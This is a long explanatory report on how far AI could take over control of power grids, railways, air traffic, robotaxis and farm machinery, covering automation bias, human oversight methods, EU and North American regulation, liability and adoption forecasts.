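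AI may have a similar effect on doctors. Researchers in Poland studied 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, this fell to 22.4% in examinations done without AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

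The Iberian grid collapse took less than 30 seconds, and sudden takeovers are hard even for skilled people. In a 2017 simulator study, 20 airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less closely when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. In another study, 26 drivers who had a warning and faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from an automated car.

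In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft and didn't recover. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

However, flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated, so automation has probably prevented many more deaths than the loss of skill has caused. Pilots also still practise emergencies regularly in simulators. There seem to be far fewer controlled experiments with grid operators or train dispatchers, so the size of these effects in their control rooms is uncertain.

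### When the advice is wrong

An operator who approves each action can still miss errors by trusting the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. In a control room, accepting a recommendation might take one click, while rejecting it means finding and testing an alternative.

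Training may help people reject wrong advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets' odds of following it were about 61% lower, after allowing for differences such as age and trust in AI. For example, if 30% of the public followed wrong advice, about 14% of the cadets would. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 19% to 81%, and cadets differ from the public in more than their training.

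*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found that AI improved overall performance and that automation bias in its purest form occurred at a rate of about 7%. The study didn't find that time pressure made this bias more frequent, but it had too few cases to rule that out.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine gave unfamiliar tasks to online workers, who had little reason to care about the answer. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own work. This is encouraging for control rooms, where the operators are also experts. But the AI in an experiment usually gives many wrong answers, so participants get far more practice at disagreeing with it than an operator whose assistant is wrong once a month.

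Explanations often fail to stop people from relying too much on AI. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2023 set of five maze experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. By the same logic, a grid operator could quickly check the statement "opening line B would put 190 MW on line A, which has a limit of 180", but a list of the factors that most influenced a neural network would give them nothing to check.

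*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, reports that fairness explanations led people working with an AI to make fairer decisions. But fairer decisions don't necessarily mean fewer mistaken approvals, and the study measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI, which also counts agreement with good advice.

Making people think before they see the AI's answer can also help. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, some had to make their own decision first, and others had to wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. The methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people disliked them. These methods would also take time that operators may not have in an emergency.

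GridOptions instead shows operators the evidence for and against several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. They say this makes operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little, which is plausible, but they base the claim on the tool's design rather than on a measured fall in errors.

### The AI4REALNET project

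AI4REALNET, the European project behind the 2026 grid challenge, studies supervision of grids, railways and air traffic together. It has a budget of about €4 million and runs until March 2027. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site CORDIS, the project covers three modes: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full AI control.

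Full human control corresponds to assisted operation, because AI can still advise. In joint learning, the AI learns from operators' feedback, and the operators learn what it does well and badly. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe highly automated railway operation, in which AI detects a problem, reschedules the trains and carries out its plan. Supervisors review the results and adjust settings such as which trains get priority, so this is closer to supervised autonomous operation than to unattended operation.

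For air traffic, the project studies how to divide airspace into sectors, a decision supervisors now make by hand. At one level of automation, the AI acts only with the supervisors' consent, and at the highest level, they can revise its decision only after it has taken effect.

Mussi and colleagues use a simple calculation to work out how long a person has to decide:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

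Suppose an overloaded line will trip at 10:20 and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output enough to prevent this, so the operator has until 10:08 to decide. If the alarm sounds at 10:00, the operator has eight minutes to understand the problem, question the AI's proposal and approve it. If the alarm sounds at 10:09, even immediate approval would be too late for the power station to respond, and only a faster action would help.

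The project has defined 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for testing its systems. The indicators for the AI cover reliability, adaptability and efficiency, and separate tests measure operators' workload and trust. Programs that simulate equipment failures and cyberattacks test how well the systems recover. Another tool is meant to predict when the AI is about to fail, which could give operators more warning before they have to take over.

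*AINETUS*, by the project's coordinator, Bessa, sets out a plan to combine the software components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. The assistant built from them, also called AINETUS, is becoming an open-source project, according to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*. Neither CORDIS nor Bessa reports results from trials with working operators, and none appear to have been published in 2026. So the project has a careful method for measuring supervision but little evidence yet on how well people supervise.

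### One person and forty cars

Robotaxis are the best real example of a few people overseeing many machines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. By late September the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000, according to Infobae. The same number of assistants would mean one for every 57 cars, but Waymo has said it adjusts staffing as its software improves.

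WeRide had 40 robotaxis per remote operator in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and Pony.ai has 20, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish report relaying an industry newsletter. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide has only three per operator, so a company's best ratio may not carry over to a new city.

It is harder to find out how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from US senator Edward Markey's office, reports that he asked seven companies in 2026 and all of them refused to answer. California's figures show that Waymo's cars stopped there for remote assistance about 73 times an hour in the third quarter of 2026. That count excludes questions the cars send without stopping. Waymo's letter to the senator says that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies.

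A simple example shows how the number of staff depends on the number of requests. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds:

people kept busy = 1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 8.3

Nine people could just keep up, but requests arrive unevenly. On standard assumptions about random arrivals, the average wait would be about 34 seconds with nine people and less than two seconds with twelve.

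If a storm or power cut made each car ask for help ten times as often, the company would need 83 people by the same calculation. Twelve people can answer 1,440 requests an hour. If every car had to stop until it got an answer, and each moving car asked ten times an hour, only about 144 cars could be moving at once. The other 856 would be stopped in the road, each waiting about 35 minutes for a reply. A company that staffs for an ordinary evening can therefore have most of its fleet stuck during a storm or power cut, even if every car and every assistant works correctly.

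Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the San Francisco power cut. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them because of dark traffic lights. Requests began to rise far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later. It has since added an automatic alert for sudden rises in these requests.

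The cars need so few assistants because the assistants don't watch them. Each assistant answers a question from one car, then moves on to the next car that sends one. This avoids Bainbridge's monitoring problem, but nobody is looking for mistakes that don't prompt a question, such as when a car fails to recognise a school bus.

Human assistants can also give wrong answers, and cars can rely on them too heavily. Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the Waymo car in Austin followed an assistant's wrong answer about a school bus.

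A self-driving vehicle that requests human help and gets no reply can usually get out of the way. Aurora (2026) says its trucks would pull safely off the freeway. A grid controller that got no reply would have to keep controlling the grid, and the controllers of neighbouring grids might also be unable to handle the event that led to the request.

### Oversight on slower timescales

People have several ways to control a fast system without watching every action.

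| Form of oversight | When people act | On a grid | With driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Days to years before | Line limits, and how far output may change at once | Permitted streets, speeds and weather |
| Approving plans | Minutes to days before | Switching plans and repairs | Routes around a closure |
| Stop controls | Seconds to minutes after somebody notices a fault | Safe only if another controller takes over | The car pulls over |
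| Later audit | Hours to months after | Recorded actions and near misses | Crashes, traffic violations and remote advice |
| Manual drills | At regular intervals | Emergencies in a simulator | Mass stoppages, with remote staff and the police |

Limits are the only item in the table that can govern an action lasting a tenth of a second, because people set them beforehand and software enforces them. How well they work depends on how well those people foresee what could happen. In Spain, for example, people set a voltage limit in advance that left too little room in 2025.

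Human approval works when operators have few enough decisions to make and enough time to make each one before its deadline. An operator who needs two minutes to examine a proposal can handle 30 an hour. If the AI sends 300, the operator will have to approve most of them unread. An operator who is too busy to respond may let a line overload if the AI must wait for consent, or let a mistake through if the AI acts unless someone objects.

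Operators can use a stop control to switch off an AI that runs a grid, but the grid has to keep running. Suppose demand is rising by 50 MW a minute when an operator disconnects the AI, and the power stations keep to their last targets. After ten minutes, the grid would be 500 MW short unless something else responded. The utility would need its conventional dispatch program and automatic generation control ready to take over at once. Operators would also have to notice that something was wrong before they used the stop control, so the problem of monitoring the AI would remain.

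Air traffic control shows how a system's design can give people more time to take over. Carvell and colleagues describe a method of giving only instructions that stay safe without a follow-up. If an AI controller used this method, a person taking over would start from a safe position. In the simulator described in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, controllers can also see the manoeuvres a program plans, if it provides them, and take over a single aircraft while the program keeps controlling the rest. Taking over one aircraft is a much smaller task than having to understand a whole sector at once.

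Audits come too late to prevent the first accident, but they can find repeated errors before one causes serious harm. Random checks aren't enough. If a controller acts every five minutes and one in 10,000 of its decisions is dangerous, a random 1% sample would include a dangerous one only about once in ten years. Auditors would do better to examine every case where the grid came close to a limit or a second program chose a different action from the controller.

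Drills are the most direct way to counter skill loss. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, and grid operators could similarly run parts of the network themselves on quiet days. They would also need simulators to practise for a collapse, which quiet days don't prepare them for. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never have to step in. Drills can't make up for a shortage of staff. Restoring a grid after a blackout takes many people, and a utility that kept only the staff it needed on ordinary days would not have enough.

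## What do law and regulators allow?

The law rarely forbids AI control outright, but it often requires a trained or accountable person to be involved. Supervised autonomous operation is therefore much easier to permit than unattended operation.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the high-risk infrastructure systems are those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways, air traffic and food production aren't on that list. Cars, trains and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, which are due to add similar requirements over time.

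Most cases depend on the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, defines it as a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

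The high-risk class therefore probably includes a program that disconnects customers to stop a grid collapse, but not one that times a battery's charging to earn more money. A learned controller that looks for the cheapest dispatch is harder to classify. Its purpose is efficiency, but a bad instruction could contribute to a blackout, which would endanger people on ventilators at home. Its developer might argue that relays and other checks would catch the error before it caused a blackout.

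The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) partly clarify which systems count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the infrastructure category as narrow, because a system has to meet several conditions at once to fall into it. But the draft appeared before the amendment changed the definition, and the guidelines won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. Keeping a person involved doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, as the law firm Cuatrecasas points out, so even an assistant that only advises operators could be in it.

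Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and monitor it for faults
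- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, except that two people must confirm certain biometric identifications. An AI could therefore switch power lines without human approval, provided that somebody could override it and a conventional controller could take over when it stopped.

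The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly forbid unattended operation, but its conditions are hard to meet with nobody on duty. A company using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The company might argue that a daily review is proportionate for a very reliable controller. No court has ruled on this, and the argument would be weak for a grid that can collapse in under a minute.

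Under the EU AI Act, developers of infrastructure AI assess their own compliance, without certification by an outside body. They must keep technical documents and logs, and declare how accurate the system is. If they break these rules, they risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, moved the date for infrastructure to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. If a utility installs a controller in November 2027 and its developer retrains it every three months, the exemption could depend on whether retraining counts as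 a significant change.

### Certified operators on North American grids

EU grid rules separately require certified staff for the real-time operation of transmission networks, and North America has a similar requirement. NERC's reliability standards became mandatory in the United States in 2007, after the 2003 blackout. One of them, PER-003, requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Candidates earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through further training.

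Another standard, TOP-001, requires the company that operates a transmission grid to keep it reliable by acting itself or instructing others. The standard also gives the operators authority over planned outages of their monitoring tools, so the IT department can't switch off the alarms without their consent.

Software couldn't be a certified system operator, because NERC defines a system operator as an individual at a control centre. But an AI could make most decisions while a certified operator was on shift, because a company's "own actions" can include automatic ones, as automatic generation control shows. An empty control room would break the staffing rule. Changing that rule would normally take an industry vote and approval by both NERC's board and the federal energy regulator.

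The company, not the operator on shift, is liable for a violation, and the maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2008 a Florida Power & Light engineer switched off protective relays while looking for a fault, which led to a large blackout. The company paid $25 million to settle the case. A company whose AI made the same mistake would probably be liable too.

NERC doesn't appear to have adopted any AI-specific standard since its 2024 white paper. Texas RE, which monitors compliance with NERC standards in most of Texas, rates AI as a moderate risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a non-binding educational talk to the industry, Dziho (2026) called AI "a tool and not a replacement for engineers or operators" and advised companies to fit it into existing NERC rules. He illustrated the need for human review with a small model that predicts which points on a network will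 have voltage problems. It was right 84% of the time but missed 5 of the 21 points at risk.

State regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and submit their AI policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for managing AI. It worries about a "growing dependency" on systems that can invent facts, suffer cyberattacks or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Known uses include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and finding spare capacity for large customers. These are all assisted operation, but the inventory could reveal other kinds of use.

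### What the security agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US, Australia, Germany and the UK, published joint advice for companies that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that they understand AI's risks, check whether they need AI at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and a way to fail safely.

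The agencies accept that AI may control equipment but want companies to limit active control "without a human in the loop". They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They also want companies to be able to return each AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds in advance for doing so. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That judgement predates the models of 2026, but the agencies' main reason, that models can state false information convincingly, still applies.

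The most restrictive advice may be about network connections. CISA and its partners prefer that companies send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI persistent access back in. This works for an assistant whose advice is carried out by a person, but an AI agent that operates breakers would need to run inside the control network or send commands through a guarded channel. The guidance is voluntary, but regulators and courts could treat it as evidence of what a careful company would do.

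### Permits for driverless cars

Road regulators have gone furthest in approving unattended machines. The rules differ widely between places, as California, Texas and Germany show.

| | Who gives permission | What the company must show | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The motor vehicle department, plus the utilities commission for passenger services | Test results and a safety case for the intended roads and conditions | A remote operator the car can contact |
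| Texas | The motor vehicle department, under a 2025 law | Mostly its own certification that the cars obey traffic law, record data and can stop safely | None specified for ordinary driving |
| Germany | The federal vehicle authority for the car, and the state for the area | Technical approval and a suitable operating area | A named technical supervisor who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre |

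Texas also bars local governments from regulating the cars, so the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to stay off the roads. California can act faster. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

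Under German law, the technical supervisor of self-driving cars doesn't have to watch each one continuously, so the role can be roughly what Waymo's remote assistants do. Britain plans to have its full regulatory system for self-driving cars in force in the second half of 2027. It will require the cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a stricter standard than the average driver used in most crash comparisons.

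### Aircraft

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on showing that AI is trustworthy. The guidance covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. The July amendment to the AI Act also requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components.

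The FAA's 2024 roadmap also favours gradual steps, beginning with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. Inspectors can test and approve a fixed program, but one that keeps learning in flight may no longer match the version they approved. Neither regulator appears to have a finished, general route for certifying AI that replaces a pilot or controller. The mandatory international code for ships is due in 2032.

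### Driverless tractors

Since the 1970s, California has required self-propelled farm machines to have an operator at the controls while they move, with narrow exceptions for very slow ones. In 2022 the state's workplace safety board rejected a petition from the tractor maker Monarch to allow driverless operation. The rule still appears to be in force, and it removes much of the reason to buy a driverless tractor because the farmer must still pay someone to sit on it. Most other American states have no equivalent rule, and Deere already sells driverless tillage systems elsewhere.

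The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and explicitly covers autonomous mobile machines. A supervisor must be able to remotely receive information from the machine and stop it or send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to run when this supervisory function is off. One person could supervise several machines from a farm office, but a farmer couldn't leave them running with nobody responsible. Tractors also have a separate EU approval law, so some driverless machines may have to meet different or additional rules.

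If a machine uses a self-learning component to keep people safe, such as a camera system that detects a child in the field, an outside body has to assess that component. The European Parliament and Council have exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission must write matching rules into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who pays for a blackout?

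Suppose a utility's AI controller opens a power line to relieve an overload. A faulty measurement has hidden the load on a second line, which trips, and a city loses 1,000 MW for six hours. If each megawatt-hour that customers go without costs them $10,000, the loss is:

1,000 MW × 6 hours × $10,000 = $60 million

Customers might recover very little of their losses. American utilities usually limit their liability in their terms of service, often to cases of gross negligence. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain won damages from Con Edison because a jury found gross negligence. But the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who fell on dark stairs, because he wasn't the utility's customer for the power in that part of the building. If an AI controller caused a blackout, customers would probably argue that the utility was grossly negligent to run it without a second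 source of measurements or a tested fallback.

The utility could try to recover its costs from the software supplier, but contracts often cap such claims. If the cap were $5 million, the utility would bear almost everything above that. A new European product liability law treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under this law, someone injured in the blackout could claim against the supplier without proving negligence, and a court could presume a defect if the technology made one too hard to prove. A factory that only lost production couldn't use the law.

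Insurance could spread the cost, but insurers have no claims history for AI grid control to base a price on. They also have to consider common-mode failure. If 50 utilities each had a 1% chance per year of a $60 million loss, an insurer covering all of them would pay an average of $30 million a year. If all 50 ran the same faulty controller, it could face $3 billion in claims at once. Since January 2026, standard American liability policies have come with optional exclusions for generative AI, so a utility's existing cover may not apply.

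### A brake, or a condition of trust?

People who see regulation as the main obstacle can cite rules that require a person however well the machine performs. California's tractor rule is the clearest case, and NERC's staffing rule could become another if AI ever outperformed certified operators. Permits also affect where companies start. Aurora launched its driverless trucks in Texas in 2025, when California didn't allow heavy driverless trucks on its roads. If the machines are safer than people, as Waymo's cars seem to be, delaying their use leads to more deaths.

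The opposing view is that companies couldn't expand without rules the public trusts. After the Wuhan stoppage, for example, China stopped Baidu's competitors, as well as Baidu, from expanding. Mandatory crash reporting also produced much of the evidence in Waymo's favour.

Robotaxis give the second view some support. California's permit rules are stricter than Texas's, yet Waymo runs a large share of its fleet around San Francisco. Those rules evidently didn't keep the company away, though a large market and nearby engineers must have helped. For grids, regulation doesn't yet seem to be the main obstacle. The AI Act and NERC's standards already allow supervised autonomous operation, and no transmission operator appears to have asked to use AI that way. The staffing rules would become the main obstacle only if a utility had an AI controller it trusted to run unsupervised.

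## How fast could the change come, and what do forecasters expect?

Even after a regulator approves a new control system, owners have to buy, install and connect it. Past systems have often taken about twenty years to go from first use to wide use, and some have taken much longer. AI could greatly shorten design and testing, but it may not make owners much more willing to replace equipment that still works.

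### Five earlier technologies

| Technology | First regular use | Wide use | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European train control | Mid-2000s | Not yet | About 10% of the main network and 19% of trains (2024) |
| Unattended metros | Early 1980s | Not yet, though common on new lines | 11% of metro track (2023) |
| Satellite tracking of US aircraft | 2001, in Alaska | 2020 | Compulsory in most busy airspace |
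| Satellite-guided tractors | Late 1990s | By 2016 | 70% of large US crop farms (2023) |
| Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel | 2020, in Phoenix | Not yet | About 0.04% of miles driven in California (2026) |

European train control is a useful comparison for AI because it changes how a working network is controlled. It supervises each train's speed, and the EU wants it to replace about 30 incompatible national systems. The European Court of Auditors' *A single European rail traffic management system* (2017) dates the idea to 1989 and the first binding specifications to 2002. The auditors found that the rail industry generally supported the idea. Even so, the first deployment plan called for 10,000 km of equipped track by the end of 2015, but only about 4,100 km were equipped a year later.

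The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) covered 12,400 km by the end of 2024, according to the EU Agency for Railways' *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (2026). EU law requires the whole core network, 62,960 km, to have it by 2030, but Railway PRO's *Trackside ERTMS deployment* reports that countries plan to equip only 51% of the core by then. Including lines outside the core, they plan to add 28,000 km in six years, or nearly 4,700 km a year. Since 2016 they have added about 1,000 km a year at most. At that rate, they would finish the core network in about 2075.

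Metros have automated faster, but still slowly. Rollingstock World's *Length of driverless metro lines can more than double by 2030* reports that UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km of unattended lines in 2023, which is lower than UITP's other figure for that year. About 50 projects under way would bring the total above 3,400 km by 2030 if they finish on time. UITP made the same assumption in its forecast for 2023, which proved too optimistic. UITP also made a more cautious forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, reported by International Railway Journal, and its own later count shows that total was reached early.

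In 2001, air traffic controllers in Alaska became the first in the US to use satellite-derived positions broadcast by aircraft. In 2010 the FAA gave aircraft owners until 2020 to install the broadcasting equipment needed to fly in busy airspace. Automatic steering for tractors spread without such a rule, from about 5% of the US corn area in 2001 to 58% in 2016, according to US Department of Agriculture surveys. Farmers who buy it save fuel and seed immediately, even if their neighbours don't buy it.

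### Why owners take so long

Network equipment lasts for decades. If owners replace it only when it wears out, then roughly:

share replaced = years the new product has been on sale ÷ equipment life

A controller that went on sale at the end of 2028 would have eight years to be installed by the end of 2036. As old equipment wears out, it could reach all taxis that last five years, about half of control-room computers that last 15, and about a quarter of trains that last 30. Owners can replace equipment early, but they lose its remaining value. Some of Germany's signalling had 15 to 20 years of life left when the European Court of Auditors examined it, so Germany chose to add the European system to the old one.

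Early buyers may also gain little until others buy. European train control works only when both the train and the track are equipped for it. The auditors found that trains Poland had bought with the system could use it on only 218 km of line.

Buying the system project by project made it more expensive. Jackson (2026), in *Co-operation is key to rapid deployment*, reports that Europe has more than 150 country-specific variants. In the same issue of *Railway Gazette International*, Thomas Wintle describes a study for the European Commission that found the average cost of fitting the system to an existing vehicle doubled from about €450,000 in 2018 to €900,000 in 2022. The study attributed the increase partly to weak competition among suppliers. The suppliers replied that at least seven companies sell the equipment and that customers' special requirements are the main cause. Suppliers benefit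 from blaming customers' requirements, but the number of variants supports their explanation.

Both sides broadly agree that approval is costly and unpredictable. Railway PRO's *Only 19% of vehicles are equipped with onboard ETCS in the EU* puts authorisation at 20% to 30% of a project's cost. The suppliers say any change to a system at the highest safety level requires retesting and recertifying the whole system. Even a simple software update may need new hardware, because the existing processors are at their limits. A grid controller that needed frequent retraining could face the same problems, unless its safety depended on a separate, unchanging checker.

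Labour agreements can delay automation until a fixed date. The contract for dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts runs until September 2030 and rules out fully automated terminals, however much AI improves before then.

### Pressures to move faster

Staff shortages give owners a reason to automate. In 2025 the FAA was more than 3,000 air traffic controllers short of its target, and the average American farmer was 58 in the 2022 farm census. But shortages can also slow automation, because the experienced people needed to test a new system are busy running the old one.

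Grids are also getting harder to run. At the end of 2024, Berkeley Lab counted about 2,300 GW of power plants and batteries waiting to connect to US grids, nearly twice the capacity of all existing plants. Developers will drop many of these projects, but operators will still have to coordinate far more small plants and batteries, and the output of many of the plants will depend on the weather.

Software is becoming cheaper too. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A national grid operator could easily have paid the old price, so the drop matters more to farms and small utilities that could never afford engineers to write control software.

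### What the forecasts say

In two of the UK government's 2030 scenarios, published in June 2026, AI matches an average person at most mental tasks by about 2030 and can complete work that takes an expert a month or longer. In one, law, custom and limited computing power keep people involved in most tasks, while in the other, economic pressure pushes people out of most of them. The Government Office for Science therefore treats AI's ability and its authority as separate questions. Robots that can cope with variable surroundings aren't widespread outside industry in either scenario, so people would still do much of the physical work on farms.

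Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates current trends. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much computing power in training as those of 2025. It also expects AI to be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description. The study covers scientific research rather than infrastructure, and Epoch AI expects less progress in physical work than in digital work.

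Epoch AI also points out that any drugs approved by 2030 under the current system are already in development, so AI is unlikely to have contributed to many of them. By the same reasoning, a controller that will run a national grid unattended in 2030 should already be in trials, but no transmission operator appears to have announced any.

Forecasts for driverless travel are more specific. Industry leaders expected robotaxis to be available on a large scale by 2030 and driverless trucking to become viable between 2028 and 2031, according to a McKinsey survey published in 2024. In 2025 the World Economic Forum and Boston Consulting Group forecast that robotaxis would operate at scale in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, but that only about 4% of new private cars would be able to drive themselves at Level 4. On those figures, most cars would still need human drivers in 2036.

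Few forecasts concern AI control of a whole network. The research company Gartner predicted in 2025 that 40% of power and utility companies would have AI-driven operators in their control rooms by 2027. "AI-driven operators" could mean anything from an assistant to a replacement for staff, so it would be hard to tell whether the prediction had come true. SESAR JU's plan for European air traffic is clearer. Software would run some phases of flight under human supervision by 2045.

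None of these is a well-defined forecast of the full claim that AI will run grids, transport and food production unattended. A checkable forecast would have to specify the country, how much of each system AI must run, and whether staff may still be on duty.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride services in high volume by 2021. It closed its self-driving venture in 2022 without having done so. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, predicted in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla gave its first public rides without an employee in the car in January 2026.

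Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so a forecast that some company would do so by the end of that year would have been right. Companies' forecasts of how soon the cars would spread were much further off. Some of these companies were raising money or trying to attract engineers, which gave them a reason to be optimistic.

Forecasts of what AI can do, by contrast, have sometimes been too low. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best model would score about 13% on a set of difficult mathematics problems by the middle of 2022. The actual score was about 50%. These few examples suggest treating forecasts of test scores differently from forecasts of what companies will install.

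### When might general AI arrive?

Forecasts for AI that can do nearly any mental task range from the late 2020s to the second half of the century. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes AI far surpassing people by the end of 2027, though the team considered later dates plausible. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. For automating every occupation rather than every task, the 2023 survey's 50% date was 2116, so the wording alone moved the forecast by decades. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026, and researchers might well give earlier dates now. Epoch AI declines to give a date because existing tests may leave out the work that is hardest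 for AI.

### The case for a fast change

People who expect a fast change start with AI that improves itself. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes how AI agents that do AI research could make years of progress in months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests this acceleration may have begun. By 2029 such agents might design a grid controller, try to make it fail in millions of simulated emergencies, prove that its safety checker works and draft the safety case. Engineers would spend weeks reviewing work that would once have taken them years.

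Network control might also need less new equipment than train control did. Grid control centres already send targets to power stations electronically, so a new dispatch program could use the same connections. One installation at ERCOT's control centre in Texas would cover far more customers than a thousand refitted trains. Countries building new networks wouldn't have to work around an old system. The same advantage has already helped European train control abroad, where the European Court of Auditors found that most projects were on new lines run by one company in one country.

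Competition could speed up adoption. If one country's grid ran safely with AI and connected data centres two years sooner as a result, its neighbours would be under pressure to copy it. A service can also grow quickly once a company trusts its software. Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week a year later.

Sceptics reply that AI can't shorten real-world testing. It could simulate a thousand winters overnight, but engineers would still have to check whether the simulator matched a real one. Ten grids would have to run for three years without a blackout to support even a modest safety claim. A utility also gains much less from removing its operators than a taxi company does from removing its drivers. If a control room with 50 staff costs $15 million a year and serves 10 million customers, removing all the staff would save each customer $1.50 a year. Most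 of the benefit would come from better decisions, which the utility could get while keeping its staff.

### The case for a slow change

The change could be slow even if AI becomes extremely capable. The European train control system had broad support, public money and a legal deadline, but 35 years after the idea first appeared, it covered only a tenth of the network. Norway's signalling programme took ten years to go from concept to first use, and its specifications kept changing during that time. Food production also depends on hundreds of millions of separate owners, many of whom have no machines for AI to control.

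Every organisation would have to adapt the AI to its own equipment and train its staff. In its slowest scenario, the Centre for Future Generations assumes that integrating AI into complex business processes takes "years, not months". That scenario also has models failing at basic reasoning in 2026, which already looks too pessimistic, but integration could take years even with more capable models. Accidents could cause further delay, as when China blocked robotaxi companies from expanding after the Wuhan stoppage.

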